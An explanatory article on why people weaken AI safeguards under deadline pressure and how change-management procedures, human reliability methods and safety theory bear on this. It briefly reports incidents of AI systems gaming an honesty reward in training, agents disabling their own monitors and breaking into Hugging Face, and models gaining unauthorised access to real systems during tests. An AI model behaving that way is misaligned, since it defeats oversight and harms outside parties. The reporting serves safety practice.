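# How people override AI safety constraints under time pressure, and how change management reduces the risk

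## What counts as a safety constraint, and who can change it

A safety constraint is any rule, setting or mechanism that people put in place to stop an AI system from causing harm. Examples include a firewall that keeps a model off the internet and a company rule about which tasks engineers may train a model on. An *override* is a person's deliberate decision to weaken, remove or disregard a constraint, with or without permission. People who build or run AI systems sometimes override constraints because a deadline is close. They reword an instruction, loosen a filter, skip a test, or let a run continue after an alarm.

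*Change management* is the procedure an organisation uses to propose, assess, approve, test, release, check and record a change. How much it can reduce hurried overrides depends on whether one person can access and change the constraint alone, which varies greatly between parts of an AI system.

### Where the constraints sit

Some constraints act during training, when developers choose the tasks and the rewards, the scores that determine which behaviour is strengthened. Others act once the model is running. The *system prompt* gives a language model the operator's standing instructions before any user speaks to it. A *classifier* is a model that scores requests, answers or actions for danger and blocks those that reach a set threshold. Tool permissions determine what an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) may do with files, commands and accounts. Network isolation cuts the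 agent's machine off from other machines. A *monitor* is a program, often an AI model, that watches a system's activity and alerts a person or stops the activity. A company's written release threshold states how dangerous a model may be before the company must hold it back or add protections.

All of these depend on *safety-relevant settings*, which are the values, prompts, files or switches that affect how well a constraint works. Companies divide the work differently, so the table shows a typical arrangement.

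| Safety constraint | Who can change it | When the change takes effect | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks and rewards | Engineers who build the tasks; reviewers who admit them to a run | In the next stretch of training, and then it stays in the model | Task versions, review decisions, saved copies of the model |
| System prompt | Anyone with write access to the prompt | At the next session | A version history, if the operator keeps one |
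| Classifier | The developer who trains it; the account owner who sets its threshold | At once for a threshold, after weeks for retraining | A configuration entry, and logs of what it blocked |
| Tool permissions | Whoever configures or launches the agent | At the next launch | A configuration file, and logs of the agent's actions |
| Network isolation | Infrastructure engineers; outside testers in their own environments | At once | Firewall rules and traffic logs |
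| Monitor | The engineers who run it, and sometimes an agent that can edit its code | At once | Often only an absence of alerts |
| Written release threshold | Senior management | At the next release decision | A new version of the document |

Training is the hardest layer to repair, because nobody can delete a lesson from a trained model the way an operator deletes a bad line from a prompt. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes two such repairs in unusual detail. In February 2026, staff found a model in mid-training gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty, so the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier saved copy. By spring, staff were producing training tasks faster than the review system could vet them. In April the company froze all changes to its production tasks for roughly a month, rebuilt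 the review process, and required every repaired task to be certified again before it could enter another run. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in the production mix for faults ranging from rewards a model could cheat to misconfiguration.

A classifier's threshold is at the other extreme. In Foundry, a platform on which companies run AI models, Microsoft lets only people with an account-owner role or higher change the setting, and a newly assigned set of filters takes effect immediately. A developer can also override the standing configuration for a single request by naming a different set of filters in its header, and a colleague who checks only the standing configuration will not see the change. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the content filters partly or fully off, but any customer may move the severity thresholds between low, medium and high, and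 Microsoft leaves control of those smaller changes to whatever procedure the customer has.

Retraining a classifier takes longer, and the new version may not reach every platform at the same time. According to an Anthropic help page, one update to a biology classifier took effect on the company's own products on 6 August 2026, with four cloud services still to follow. Until those services receive the update, the same model's protection depends on where a customer uses it.

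Defaults matter for the layers that engineers can change immediately. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless someone opens a path, so an engineer who forgets to configure access now leaves a cluster with too little rather than too much. It is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally launching agents with weaker protections than the company intends.

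A monitor that someone has switched off is as silent as one with nothing to report. AI agents can disable monitors too. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. One agent switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system, and another removed its own monitor while copying code. Neither was an override in the sense used here, since no person decided on it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has proposed tamper-proof records of agents' actions, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*. Such records would at least show whether agents were active while a monitor was silent.

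### Four events that reports confuse

When a safeguard turns out to have been weaker than it should have been, one of four things has usually happened.

- In an unauthorised change, a person alters a constraint without the permission the organisation requires. Someone bypassed xAI's review process in May 2025 and edited the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, as VentureBeat reported.
- In an authorised weakening, the person has that permission. Anthropic lets selected testers run Claude models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, to measure what the models can do.
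- A *misconfiguration* is a setting that is wrong by mistake, with no decision to weaken safety. In one outside tester's environment, someone had left internet access open by accident.
- In a decision not to act on an alarm, the constraint works and a person disregards it. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June 2026, and on-call staff judged that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

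"Override" covers changing a constraint without authorisation, weakening one with authorisation, and disregarding an alarm. In each case, a person knows about a constraint and decides that the system will run with less of it. Disregarding an alarm is the least obvious kind of override because it changes no settings and so would not appear in a list of configuration changes. But an alarm only protects people if someone responds to it. Anthropic found the same problem in its training reviews. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed automated flags as false positives, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

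Calling a decision an "override" does not imply that it was wrong. A tester who wants to know what a model can do has good reason to remove its safeguards, and many dismissed alarms are false. OpenAI's agents went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In its own report, OpenAI acknowledged only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, which is a fair description of how such decisions look before anyone knows the outcome.

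Misconfiguration falls outside the definition because nobody chooses it. It still belongs in change management because a deliberate change can remove the protection that would have made the mistake harmless, as happened in the incidents Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. In three cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately removed the models' safeguards. This was a *temporary removal*, an authorised and time-limited suspension of a safety constraint. It called for a *compensating measure*, a substitute protection that stays in place for as long as the suspension lasts. A sealed test environment had to serve as that measure, but the environment was open to the internet, although the model had been told it had no internet access. Anthropic concluded that it had largely been relying on a single layer of defence.

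Deliberate overrides and mistakes are also hard to tell apart afterwards. An open network port looks the same whether an engineer opened it to save time or forgot to close it, and only a record of who asked for what can show which happened. A check before the run would catch both, and Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the network configuration before every evaluation begins.

### The steps of a controlled change

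The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011), which Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues (2019) reissued, describes a procedure for ordinary IT that applies to AI systems with little change. The steps below combine that procedure with the gradual release that large online services practise.

1. *Request.* The person who wants the change writes down what it is and why. Someone also decides whether the change needs control at all, since NIST lets organisations exempt some types or approve them in advance. A company that exempts threshold edits has cancelled the remaining steps for them.
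2. *Risk assessment.* People who know the system work out what could go wrong, how likely it is, and what the change does to protections already in place. That last part is easy to overlook. NIST's example is a database upgrade that halts the auditing software for as long as the upgrade takes.
3. *Approval.* A board or a designated person accepts the change, rejects it, or accepts it on condition of extra protections. Software teams often rely on *peer review*, the approval of a change by a qualified person who did not write it.
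4. *Test.* Engineers try the change away from real users. Part of this can be an *automated compliance check*, a test run by software that blocks a change or a run if it fails a stated safety rule.
5. *Staged release.* In a *staged rollout* the change goes to a small share of users or machines first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong.
6. *Verification.* Someone confirms that the change works as intended in the live system. NIST does not count a change as complete before this, because a harmless change can do damage if staff install it badly.
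7. *Record.* The organisation files the request, the analysis, the decision and the new configuration. CSF Tools' *CM-3*, a copy of one entry in NIST's catalogue of security controls, leaves the organisation to set how long it keeps them.
8. *Rollback.* If trouble appears, engineers return to the last version known to work. Most changes never need this step, but it is available only to an organisation that kept the old version.

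NIST's own list has no staged release, and it puts testing before approval so that the board sees the results before it decides. That order seems better for safety-relevant settings. An approver who signs before the test has only the proposer's estimate to go on, and if the test goes badly, someone must be willing to reopen a decision that everyone thought was settled.

This procedure does not constrain anyone who can bypass it, so NIST pairs it with access restrictions. The organisation decides who may make which changes and configures its systems to block everyone else. NIST also acknowledges that changes outside the process are not uncommon, and it provides for the *emergency change*, which staff make under a shortened procedure because waiting would itself do harm. The board reviews the change as soon as practicable afterwards. An approaching launch date does not by itself meet the definition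 of an emergency change.

### A running example

The following case is invented. A service handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier wrongly blocks 2% of the ordinary sessions and misses 5% of the dangerous ones. Two days before a launch, an engineer proposes a new threshold that would reduce wrong blocks to 0.5% of ordinary sessions but increase misses to 15% of dangerous ones.

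| Sessions per day | Current threshold | Proposed threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions wrongly blocked | about 200,000 | about 50,000 | 150,000 fewer |
| Dangerous sessions missed | 5 | 15 | 10 more |

The first row is easy to notice because blocked users complain, support staff count the complaints, and the product team charts them. A dangerous session that the classifier missed looks like an ordinary one in the logs, so the second row goes unnoticed. Summary statistics make it even easier to miss. Total errors fall by three quarters and overall accuracy rises from 98.0% to 99.5%, so a team that tracks only accuracy would record the change as a clear success.

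The engineer needs a test set of sessions that experts have already identified as dangerous. With 200 of those, anyone could see in an afternoon that the current threshold misses about 10 and the proposed one about 30. Reading a random sample of sessions would not help much, because at the proposed threshold only about one session in 670,000 is a dangerous one that the service misses. A reviewer who read 10,000 random sessions every day would find one about every two months.

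The proposal might still be right. It avoids wrongly blocking 15,000 ordinary users for each additional dangerous session it lets through. Most people would accept that trade if "dangerous" means an offensive joke, but very few would if it means help with a biological weapon. The change procedure can show both rows to someone with the authority to choose.

Anthropic has faced the same trade-off in both directions. Its model Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked many requests the company knew were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this buffer a safety margin. After researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, the company trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August it loosened the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving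 Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests were diverted to a less capable model. It gives no comparable figure for harmful and dual-use research content, saying only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on it.

The two cases differ because Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Better training can reduce both wrong blocks and misses, while moving a threshold reduces wrong blocks only by increasing misses. But the retraining took Anthropic several weeks, and the engineer in the example has two days.

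## Why people short of time switch safety measures off

The deadline can push the engineer in the running example towards the looser threshold in two ways. Haste may impair her judgement, so that she considers fewer alternatives, checks less and sticks to the plan she has already begun. Or her judgement may be fine, and she may loosen the threshold because that is the only way she can reduce the classifier's wrong blocks before the launch.

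The remedy depends on why someone switches a safeguard off. If haste has impaired her judgement, she needs more time or a colleague who is less rushed. More time won't change her mind if she has correctly worked out that the safeguard would delay her by a week, while the harm it prevents would fall on strangers. In that case, she will leave it alone only if it becomes easier to work with or if she cannot change it by herself.

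### What haste does to judgement

Psychologists have several theories of time pressure, and not all of them predict harm. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) sets out the main ones before reviewing 102 papers on software work, selected from 5,414 sources. The simplest is the speed–accuracy trade-off, in which people tend to make worse decisions the faster they decide. Biologists have found the same pattern in ants and bumblebees. "Tunnelling" is the habit of putting short-term goals first when something is scarce. A developer short of time picks the fix that is quickest to write, even if it causes problems later. The Yerkes–Dodson law, from the early twentieth century, implies that a mild deadline should help. It holds that pressure makes people more alert, and that alertness improves performance up to a point and harms it after that.

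In one experiment in the review, Fehrenbacher and Smith recorded where participants looked while choosing software to acquire, some of them under time pressure. The hurried participants worked faster, looked at each item for less time and concentrated on higher-level topics, while the others spent more effort on details. The hurried participants also felt less confident and were keener to postpone the decision, so haste did not make them reckless. In the running example, overall accuracy is the high-level figure, and the ten additional dangerous sessions are a detail.

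In the same experiment, participants searched for information best when they were short of time and also had to explain their choice in writing. Requiring a written reason in change requests may therefore improve the decision as well as document it, though this is only one experiment, and it was about buying software.

The evidence that hurried people persist with a failing plan is thinner. The best-known cases come from aviation. Flight Safety Foundation (1993) used NASA data to describe a "hurry-up syndrome", in which a perceived or actual need to hurry degrades a pilot's performance. Its leading example is the collision between a KLM and a Pan Am airliner. The cockpit recorder captured a captain urging haste before the weather closed in again, and the Pan Am crew had already waited more than an hour because the KLM aircraft was refuelling in front of them. However, accidents are a poor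 test of a theory because nobody collects recordings of hurried crews who took off safely.

Experiments on software projects suggest the opposite. Lee and colleagues found that people under high time pressure were less willing to continue a troubled project, and Park and colleagues found that they were more willing to report bad news. Perhaps a close deadline makes it harder to pretend that a failing project will recover. If so, the effect would offer little protection here, because an engineer who loosens a threshold thinks she has fixed the launch and doesn't see herself as persisting with a failing project.

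### Putting a number on time pressure: HEART and SPAR-H

Safety engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries have tried to calculate how much haste raises the probability that a person will get a task wrong. Their field is called human reliability analysis, and one of its simpler methods is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Williams first proposed in 1985. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016), a review of the evidence for the method, describes nine generic types of task, each with a nominal probability of error. It also lists 38 "error-producing conditions", each with a multiplier for the most that it should raise that probability. Unfamiliarity with the task has a multiplier of about 17, shortage of time about 11 and boredom about 1.4.

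An analyst picks the task type, picks the conditions that apply, and judges what proportion of each condition's full effect is present, from 0 to 1. *Nurse-Task Matching Decision Support System Based on FSPC-HEART Method*, which applies the technique to nursing, gives the formula. With one condition it is:

error probability = nominal probability × [(multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

With several conditions, the analyst works out the square bracket for each and multiplies them all together.

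Suppose an engineer must check a classifier's test results against the release criteria, and the analyst puts the nominal probability of a mistake at 0.02, or one in 50. Time is short, and the analyst judges that half of the full effect of time pressure applies. The multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, which raises the probability of a mistake to 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, or about one in eight.

That answer depends heavily on the analyst's choice of one half. With a proportion of 0.1 the result would be 0.04, and with the full effect it would be 0.22. The formula can also produce a probability above 1, which is impossible, when several conditions apply. If the engineer is also new to the task and the analyst again applies half the effect, unfamiliarity adds a factor of (17 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 9, and the result is 0.02 × 6 × 9 = 1.08.

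SPAR-H, which researchers at Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has a simpler structure. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, explain where its numbers came from. The analyst starts from 0.01 for a diagnosis, meaning a task of detecting or deciding something, or 0.001 for an action such as turning a switch. Eight factors then multiply that figure, among them available time, stress, complexity and training:

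error probability = nominal probability × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × … × multiplier 8

The time multipliers in the 2005 version come from THERP, a 1983 nuclear industry handbook that lists how likely a control-room crew is to misdiagnose an abnormal event after a given number of minutes.

| Available time in SPAR-H | Matching diagnosis time in THERP | Multiplier | Probability of a wrong diagnosis |
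|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 1 minute | None: the analyst assumes failure | 1 |
| Barely adequate | 20 minutes | 10 | 0.1 |
| Nominal | 30 minutes | 1 | 0.01 |
| Extra | 1 hour | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Expansive | 1 day | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

An analyst who also rates the crew's stress as high doubles the error probability, so a diagnosis made in barely adequate time has an error probability of 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2.

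SPAR-H's factor of 10 measures the time available to diagnose a fault, which is different from the pressure of a deadline, so its closeness to HEART's 11 is less reassuring than it seems. The factor is the difference between having 20 and 30 minutes in a reactor control room. Taken literally, SPAR-H's table would give the engineer with two days before a launch more than "expansive" time and almost no chance of error. She still feels rushed because of everything else she has to finish in those two days.

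HEART's figure rests on a broader but thin literature. Bell and Williams searched some 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources for studies with at least ten participants per condition, participants representative of working people, and usable counts of errors. Only 180 papers qualified across all 38 conditions. From these they estimated a worst case for each condition, using expert judgement to deal with outliers. They kept 32 of the original multipliers, including the one for time. But they kept a multiplier if new evidence supported it *or* if they found nothing to challenge it, so the decision to keep it only weakly confirms it. Williams was also reviewing his own method, and his company paid part of the cost. Bell and Williams are confident that the conditions affect performance and about their relative order, but much less sure of the size of each effect.

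Boring and Blackman are similarly cautious about SPAR-H. Its developers used expert judgement wherever THERP had no matching value. The factors may overlap, and their effects may not multiply in the way the formula requires. Boring and Blackman conclude that the method does not guarantee valid estimates. The NRC has since added another method, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*.

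Some evidence favours these methods as a whole. *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk*, a study of medication errors, describes a validation in which Kirwan and colleagues compared estimates from HEART, THERP and a third technique with known error rates and found a significant overall correlation. That supports using the methods to rank tasks by risk, but it does not show that 0.12 is right for any particular task or that 11 is the right multiplier for haste.

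The more serious limitation for this subject is that these calculations estimate only mistakes. The 0.12 is the chance that a hurried engineer misreads a test result, and it excludes cases where she reads it correctly and loosens the classifier anyway. One HEART condition, "a conflict of short term and long term objectives", comes close to describing that choice, but Bell and Williams report that nobody has researched it systematically.

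### What studies of software teams have found

Software teams are the closest well-studied group to the people who maintain AI safeguards. Kuutila and colleagues asked separately whether pressure makes people faster and whether it makes their work worse, two questions that managers often treat as one.

Time pressure mostly speeds up work. Seven papers found that it improved efficiency, two found that it helped up to a point and then hurt, and two found that it reduced efficiency. Nine papers found that quality declined under time pressure and three found that it improved, though in two of those three the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The reviewers counted the direction of every result whether or not it was statistically significant, so the nine include some weak findings too. They conclude that time pressure lowers quality, and suspect that this is because people spend less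 time on the work.

Controlled experiments show the trade-off most clearly. In Mäntylä and Itkonen's experiment on manual software testing, testers under time pressure found fewer defects but more per hour. They calculated that several hurried testers could together find about as many defects as unhurried ones with 59% less effort, or 71% more defects with the same effort. So a few quick checks may work better than one slow one, provided that the testers work independently and do not all overlook the same defect. In another experiment, students who reviewed requirements and wrote test cases under time pressure had a similar gain in efficiency, with no clear loss of quality.

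Time pressure does not always make people work faster. Topi and colleagues found that people writing database queries under time pressure were no faster and wrote fewer correct queries. The researchers attributed this to participants having no good way to speed the task up. The same may be true of working out which dangerous sessions a new threshold would miss. An engineer can skip that analysis, but she cannot do it much faster by trying harder.

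Nan and Harter's field study is the most careful test of the idea that moderate pressure is harmless. They used regression models to predict how much time and work 66 company projects took, controlling for size, complexity, quality and the maturity of the company's process. They examined budget pressure and schedule pressure separately. With tighter budgets, projects at first took less time and work, but beyond a certain point they took more. They found no such turning point for schedules, where more pressure was associated with shorter projects and less work.

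Defects followed a different pattern. Projects under more budget pressure had fewer defects for their size (correlation −0.51), while projects under more schedule pressure had more (0.51). These correlations don't control for other factors, so something else, such as project difficulty, could explain either one. But an approaching launch date is schedule pressure, and the study offers no evidence that schedule pressure improves quality.

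Other companies took on tight schedules with no clear loss of quality. Hale and colleagues found no extra defects in projects with expedited schedules, and a separate study found a slight decline in quality under schedule pressure that could easily have been chance. Both sets of projects came from organisations rated highly for the discipline of their software process (level 3 in the first study and level 5, the top level, in the second). A disciplined process may be what protects quality under pressure, which would support the case for change management, but neither study compared disciplined companies with chaotic ones, so this remains a plausible guess.

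The damage was clearer where people had to divide their attention. Cataldo measured time pressure by how many tasks a distributed team was doing at once, and the expected number of defects rose by 47.1% between the lowest and highest values. In a telecom company, engineers traced 40% of all defects to time pressure, but the share was 17% for missing or wrong functions and 70% for faulty algorithms. A badly chosen threshold is more like a faulty algorithm, which can run for months before anyone notices, than a missing function, which is easy to see in a demonstration.

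These studies support only the modest claim that people in a hurry can get more done per hour, and that part of the time they save usually comes from checking less. None of the studies measured how often people weaken a safety constraint. Defects are usually accidents, and most of these teams were building ordinary business software.

### When the safeguard is in the way

Software developers report dropping quality checks when they are short of time. In a survey of 226 people from companies of many sizes and countries, time pressure was the most common obstacle to software review, named in 75% of answers. In a study of 31 developers at four companies, developers stopped programming in pairs near a release date and worked alone to get more done. Rahmandad and Weiss interviewed developers who said they worked harder under pressure but also skipped code reviews, unit tests (small automatic checks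 of individual pieces of code) and documentation. In six of the eight failed projects that Verner and colleagues examined, an overambitious delivery date had led the team to drop quality checks.

These people may have been judging reasonably. A review takes an hour today, and the defect it would have caught may appear next year, when someone else is responsible. Lavallée and Robillard saw this happen at a telecom company where a technical problem needed one company-wide solution. No team had the budget for it, so at least 12 teams each applied the same cheap patch. Each team's choice made sense for its own budget, but the company still had the problem and now had a dozen patches to maintain.

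Self-reports need some caution, since people may blame a lack of time for skipping a review because it sounds more respectable than finding reviews tedious. In another survey, on why code departs from its design, developers rated deadlines as the least important cause, and 27% said deadlines never had that effect. They rated an impractical or incomplete design as more important. People work around a rule that does not fit the job even when they have plenty of time, and a deadline gives them one more reason to do so.

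Factories have the same problem. A guard on a machine protects the operator's hands, but it may also block the view of the workpiece or stop the machine each time the operator clears a jam. An operator with a quota to meet may tape down the switch that detects whether the guard is open. Under ISO 14119, the international standard for such switches and other interlocks, the designer assesses the *incentive to defeat* the interlock before the machine goes on sale.

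The assessment covers each task in turn, including production, setting up, cleaning and clearing jams. For each one, the designer asks whether the operator can do it with the interlock working, and what the operator would gain by bypassing it, such as speed, convenience or a better view. If there is much to gain, the designer should first try to remove the reason for bypassing it, for example by adding a slow-speed mode in which a technician can safely adjust the machine with the guard open. Making the interlock physically harder to defeat is only a supplement, because an operator who still cannot do the job with the guard closed will look for another way to bypass it.

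The same questions apply to AI safeguards. For example, a coding agent, which is a model that writes and runs code on a programmer's computer, may ask permission before each command. The programmer can work with these prompts on, but has to stay at the keyboard to answer them. Approving everything unread, or turning the prompts off, saves time and attention, and a warning about careless approval would not change that. Letting the agent run harmless commands freely inside a sealed environment, and ask only about commands that reach outside it, would remove most of the reason to approve without reading.

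In the running example, the engineer cannot both launch on time and reduce the number of angry users while keeping the current threshold. If she loosens it, she gets a launch with fewer complaints and does not see the downside. A lock on the setting would stop her, at least until she found someone who could unlock it. A quick way for wrongly blocked users to appeal would also give her less reason to change it.

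### Why people stop believing alarms

People routinely underestimate how much wrong alarms add to the incentive to switch safety measures off. In the running example, nearly all of the classifier's blocks are wrong, even though it blocks only 2% of ordinary sessions at the current threshold. This is because ordinary sessions outnumber dangerous ones by about 100,000 to one.

| Per day | Current threshold | Proposed threshold |
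|---|---|---|
| Sessions blocked in total | about 200,100 | about 50,100 |
| Blocks that were correct | 95 | 85 |
| Correct blocks as a share of all blocks | 1 in about 2,100 | 1 in about 590 |

A reviewer who examines 200 blocked sessions a day will find a dangerous one about once every two working weeks. A colleague who dismisses every block without reading it will be right 99.95% of the time and finish much earlier. Both learn from experience, correctly, that the classifier is nearly always wrong when it blocks a session.

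Most blocks are wrong mainly because dangerous sessions are so rare. If one session in 100 were dangerous, the same classifier with the same settings would be right in about one block out of three, and people would take it seriously. At the actual rate, for even one block in ten to be right, the classifier would have to wrongly block less than 0.01% of ordinary sessions, down from 2%, while still catching 95 of the 100 dangerous ones. That would require a far better classifier, or a second check of only the sessions the classifier flags.

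The table also shows that each of the classifier's blocks is more than three times as likely to be correct under the looser threshold. Staff would find the alarm more believable, but it would miss three times as many dangerous sessions. A team that judges an alarm by how often it is right therefore has a reasonable argument for weakening it.

### Many overrides are correct

A serious objection to treating every override as a lapse is that people who override an alarm are usually right, because the alarm was usually false. A reviewer who releases an ordinary user's blocked session has corrected an error. Investigating each of the 200,000 daily blocks for one minute would take more than 400 people working full time. A rule against dismissing alarms would halt the service, and staff would probably find a way around it within days.

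Ignoring a block is usually the right call, but the rare mistake can be bad enough to outweigh that. If one block in 2,100 is correct, ignoring a block is worthwhile on average only if a dangerous session does less than about 2,100 times the harm of stopping an ordinary one. A rude joke surely falls below that threshold, but substantial help with a biological weapon surely exceeds it, so reviewers should uphold the classifier's blocks there even though 2,099 out of 2,100 are wrong. This is hard to see from the reviewer's position, because she dismisses blocks one at a time, each dismissal is almost certainly harmless, and a deadline makes the harm of stopping a session feel larger.

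The share of alarms that people override shows little about whether they override the right ones. If 50 of 1,000 alarms are genuine, a team that overrides only the 950 false ones has made no mistakes. A manager who looks only at the override rate would think a team that overrides 900 is more careful, even if those 900 include all 50 genuine alarms. The useful measure is the share of *genuine* alarms that people override, and finding it requires someone to investigate alarms that others have already dismissed.

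In the running example, a random sample of dismissals would contain hardly any genuine alarms, so planting known cases is quicker. A team could add 20 sessions that experts have confirmed as dangerous to the reviewers' ordinary queue, then compare how many the reviewers release in a quiet week and in the week before a launch. The test would also help to separate the two ways a deadline does harm. If reviewers open the planted sessions and misread them, haste is impairing their judgement, but if they release them unopened, they have stopped believing the classifier, and more time alone is unlikely to change their minds.

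## How organisations turn deadlines into pressure on safety work

The engineer in the running example has two days because someone above her chose a launch date, probably months earlier, before anyone knew how many ordinary users the classifier would block. Nobody has told her to weaken the classifier. The sales team promised customers the date, a manager divided the remaining time into milestones, and she was left responsible for the one setting that could still delay the launch. An organisation can put this pressure on safety work even if everyone in it cares about safety.

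### How a launch date reaches the engineer

Safety testing usually comes last, because engineers cannot test a system they have not finished building, so every earlier delay reduces the time left for it. Suppose a team plans ten weeks of building and two weeks of testing before a fixed launch date. If building overruns by a fairly ordinary 15%, or a week and a half, only half a week is left for testing, a cut of three quarters. The team may be able to shorten testing without anyone's approval, while moving the date or dropping a feature would need a senior person's agreement.

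A test that finds a serious fault in the last week delays the launch, and colleagues tend to blame the testers, even though the team that built the system had ten weeks to avoid the fault. Testers notice this, so even if they never hide a bad result, they have a reason to pick tests that will finish on time and to call a borderline result a pass.

Who is responsible for the risk also matters. In the running example, the product manager is responsible for the launch date and the support team for complaints. If nobody is responsible for the ten additional dangerous sessions a day, the engineer cannot get a decision about them. Everyone she could ask wants fewer complaints, and none of them has the authority to accept more misses. She will probably move the threshold herself, and the company will then be running a risk that nobody with the authority to accept it has approved.

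### Rasmussen's drift towards the limit

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained how such pressures add up in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation loses too much money to survive; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Inside the boundaries, people have a good deal of freedom and use it to try small changes in how they do the job. But managers push them away from financial failure, and they also look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

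People find that limit hard to see, and several layers of protection can make it harder. When someone weakens one layer, they see no effect because the others still work. People in different departments can each weaken a layer without knowing that others have done the same. Eventually an ordinary slip passes through all the weakened layers, and investigators trace the failure to the person who slipped.

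If Rasmussen was right, tracing an accident backwards should reveal many decisions, spread over months and departments, that each made sense to the person making it. Disciplining the last person involved should do little to prevent the next accident, because another everyday slip would have set off the first one anyway. A safety campaign should work only while managers keep it up, because the opposing pressures never stop. Rasmussen therefore wanted organisations to make the limit visible and teach people how to work near it. In the running example, that could mean putting an estimate of missed dangerous sessions on the same chart as the complaints.

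### Vaughan and the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in detail in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died. Rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold.

Engineers had been finding damage to these rings after flights since 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but after each finding they analysed it, concluded that the joint still had enough margin, and cleared the shuttle to fly again. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

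Vaughan concluded that the managers had largely followed the rules, contrary to the usual story that they had broken them under schedule pressure and gambled with the crew's lives. She described a process she called *normalization of deviance*, in which a group sees something that departs from its own standard, finds a reason to accept it, suffers no harm, and comes to treat it as normal. In her account, schedule pressure mattered mostly because people had worked under it for so long that they took it for granted.

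The table helps explain why an uneventful record is so persuasive. It shows the probability that the service in the running example gets through 90 days without serious harm at the current threshold, at the proposed one, and after a further loosening that triples the misses again. It assumes that one missed dangerous session in 10,000 leads to serious harm.

| Dangerous sessions missed per day | Expected serious harms in 90 days | Chance of 90 days without serious harm |
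|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.045 | 96% |
| 15 | 0.135 | 87% |
| 45 | 0.405 | 67% |

A team that loosens the threshold will most likely go a quarter without an incident and conclude that the change was safe. But a quarter without an incident is likely at either threshold, and somewhat more likely at the old one, so the team can learn very little from it about how much risk the change added. If they loosen the threshold again because of that result, the risk will be nine times its original level, and the chance of another quarter without an incident will still be two in three.

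Unlike Rasmussen's workers, who approach a limit they cannot see, Vaughan's engineers could see their limit, but they revised it as they went along and documented their reasons. Her account predicts that outsiders will find a practice alarming long after insiders have stopped noticing it, and that the paperwork will be in order. This is a problem for change management because an approval procedure can produce that paperwork while the limit keeps moving. A partial remedy is to compare each request with the original limit as well as the last approved one. An approver who sees the limit rise from 15 misses to 45 may think of it as a threefold increase, when it is a ninefold increase from the original 5.

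### Both theories are easy to apply after the fact

After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find an earlier relaxation of a rule and call it drift. Shuttles also flew with many other accepted risks that never caused the loss of a shuttle, and researchers have studied those decisions far less. If an organisation has had no accident, a believer in drift can always say that the organisation has not reached the limit yet. A theory that no record could contradict would not help a manager much in deciding whether to approve the next change.

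Relaxing a rule can also be correct, as when Anthropic retrained and loosened Fable 5's biology classifier. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an organisation has learned that a rule is too strict or is drifting away from it.

An organisation can tell drift from learning if it decides beforehand what to count. It could record every exception to its release criteria, with the reason and the number of days left before launch. If the organisation is drifting, most exceptions are likely to loosen the criteria, occur close to a launch and be justified on the grounds that nothing went wrong last time. If it is learning, some exceptions are likely to tighten the criteria, and most are likely to follow new test results.

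### The GPT-4o testing schedule

Public evidence from AI companies falls well short of such a record. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is an early and unusually detailed case. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it judges whether a model is too risky to release. The Washington Post reported that year that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week. Three unnamed people familiar with the matter said safety staff felt pressured to hurry, and one said "we basically failed at the process".

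Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. An unnamed member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that one week was enough to complete them but conceded that the timing was "squeezed". The critics and the company's representative therefore agree on the schedule, which makes it the best-supported fact in the account. They disagree about whether the testing was good enough, and an outsider cannot judge that from the number of days.

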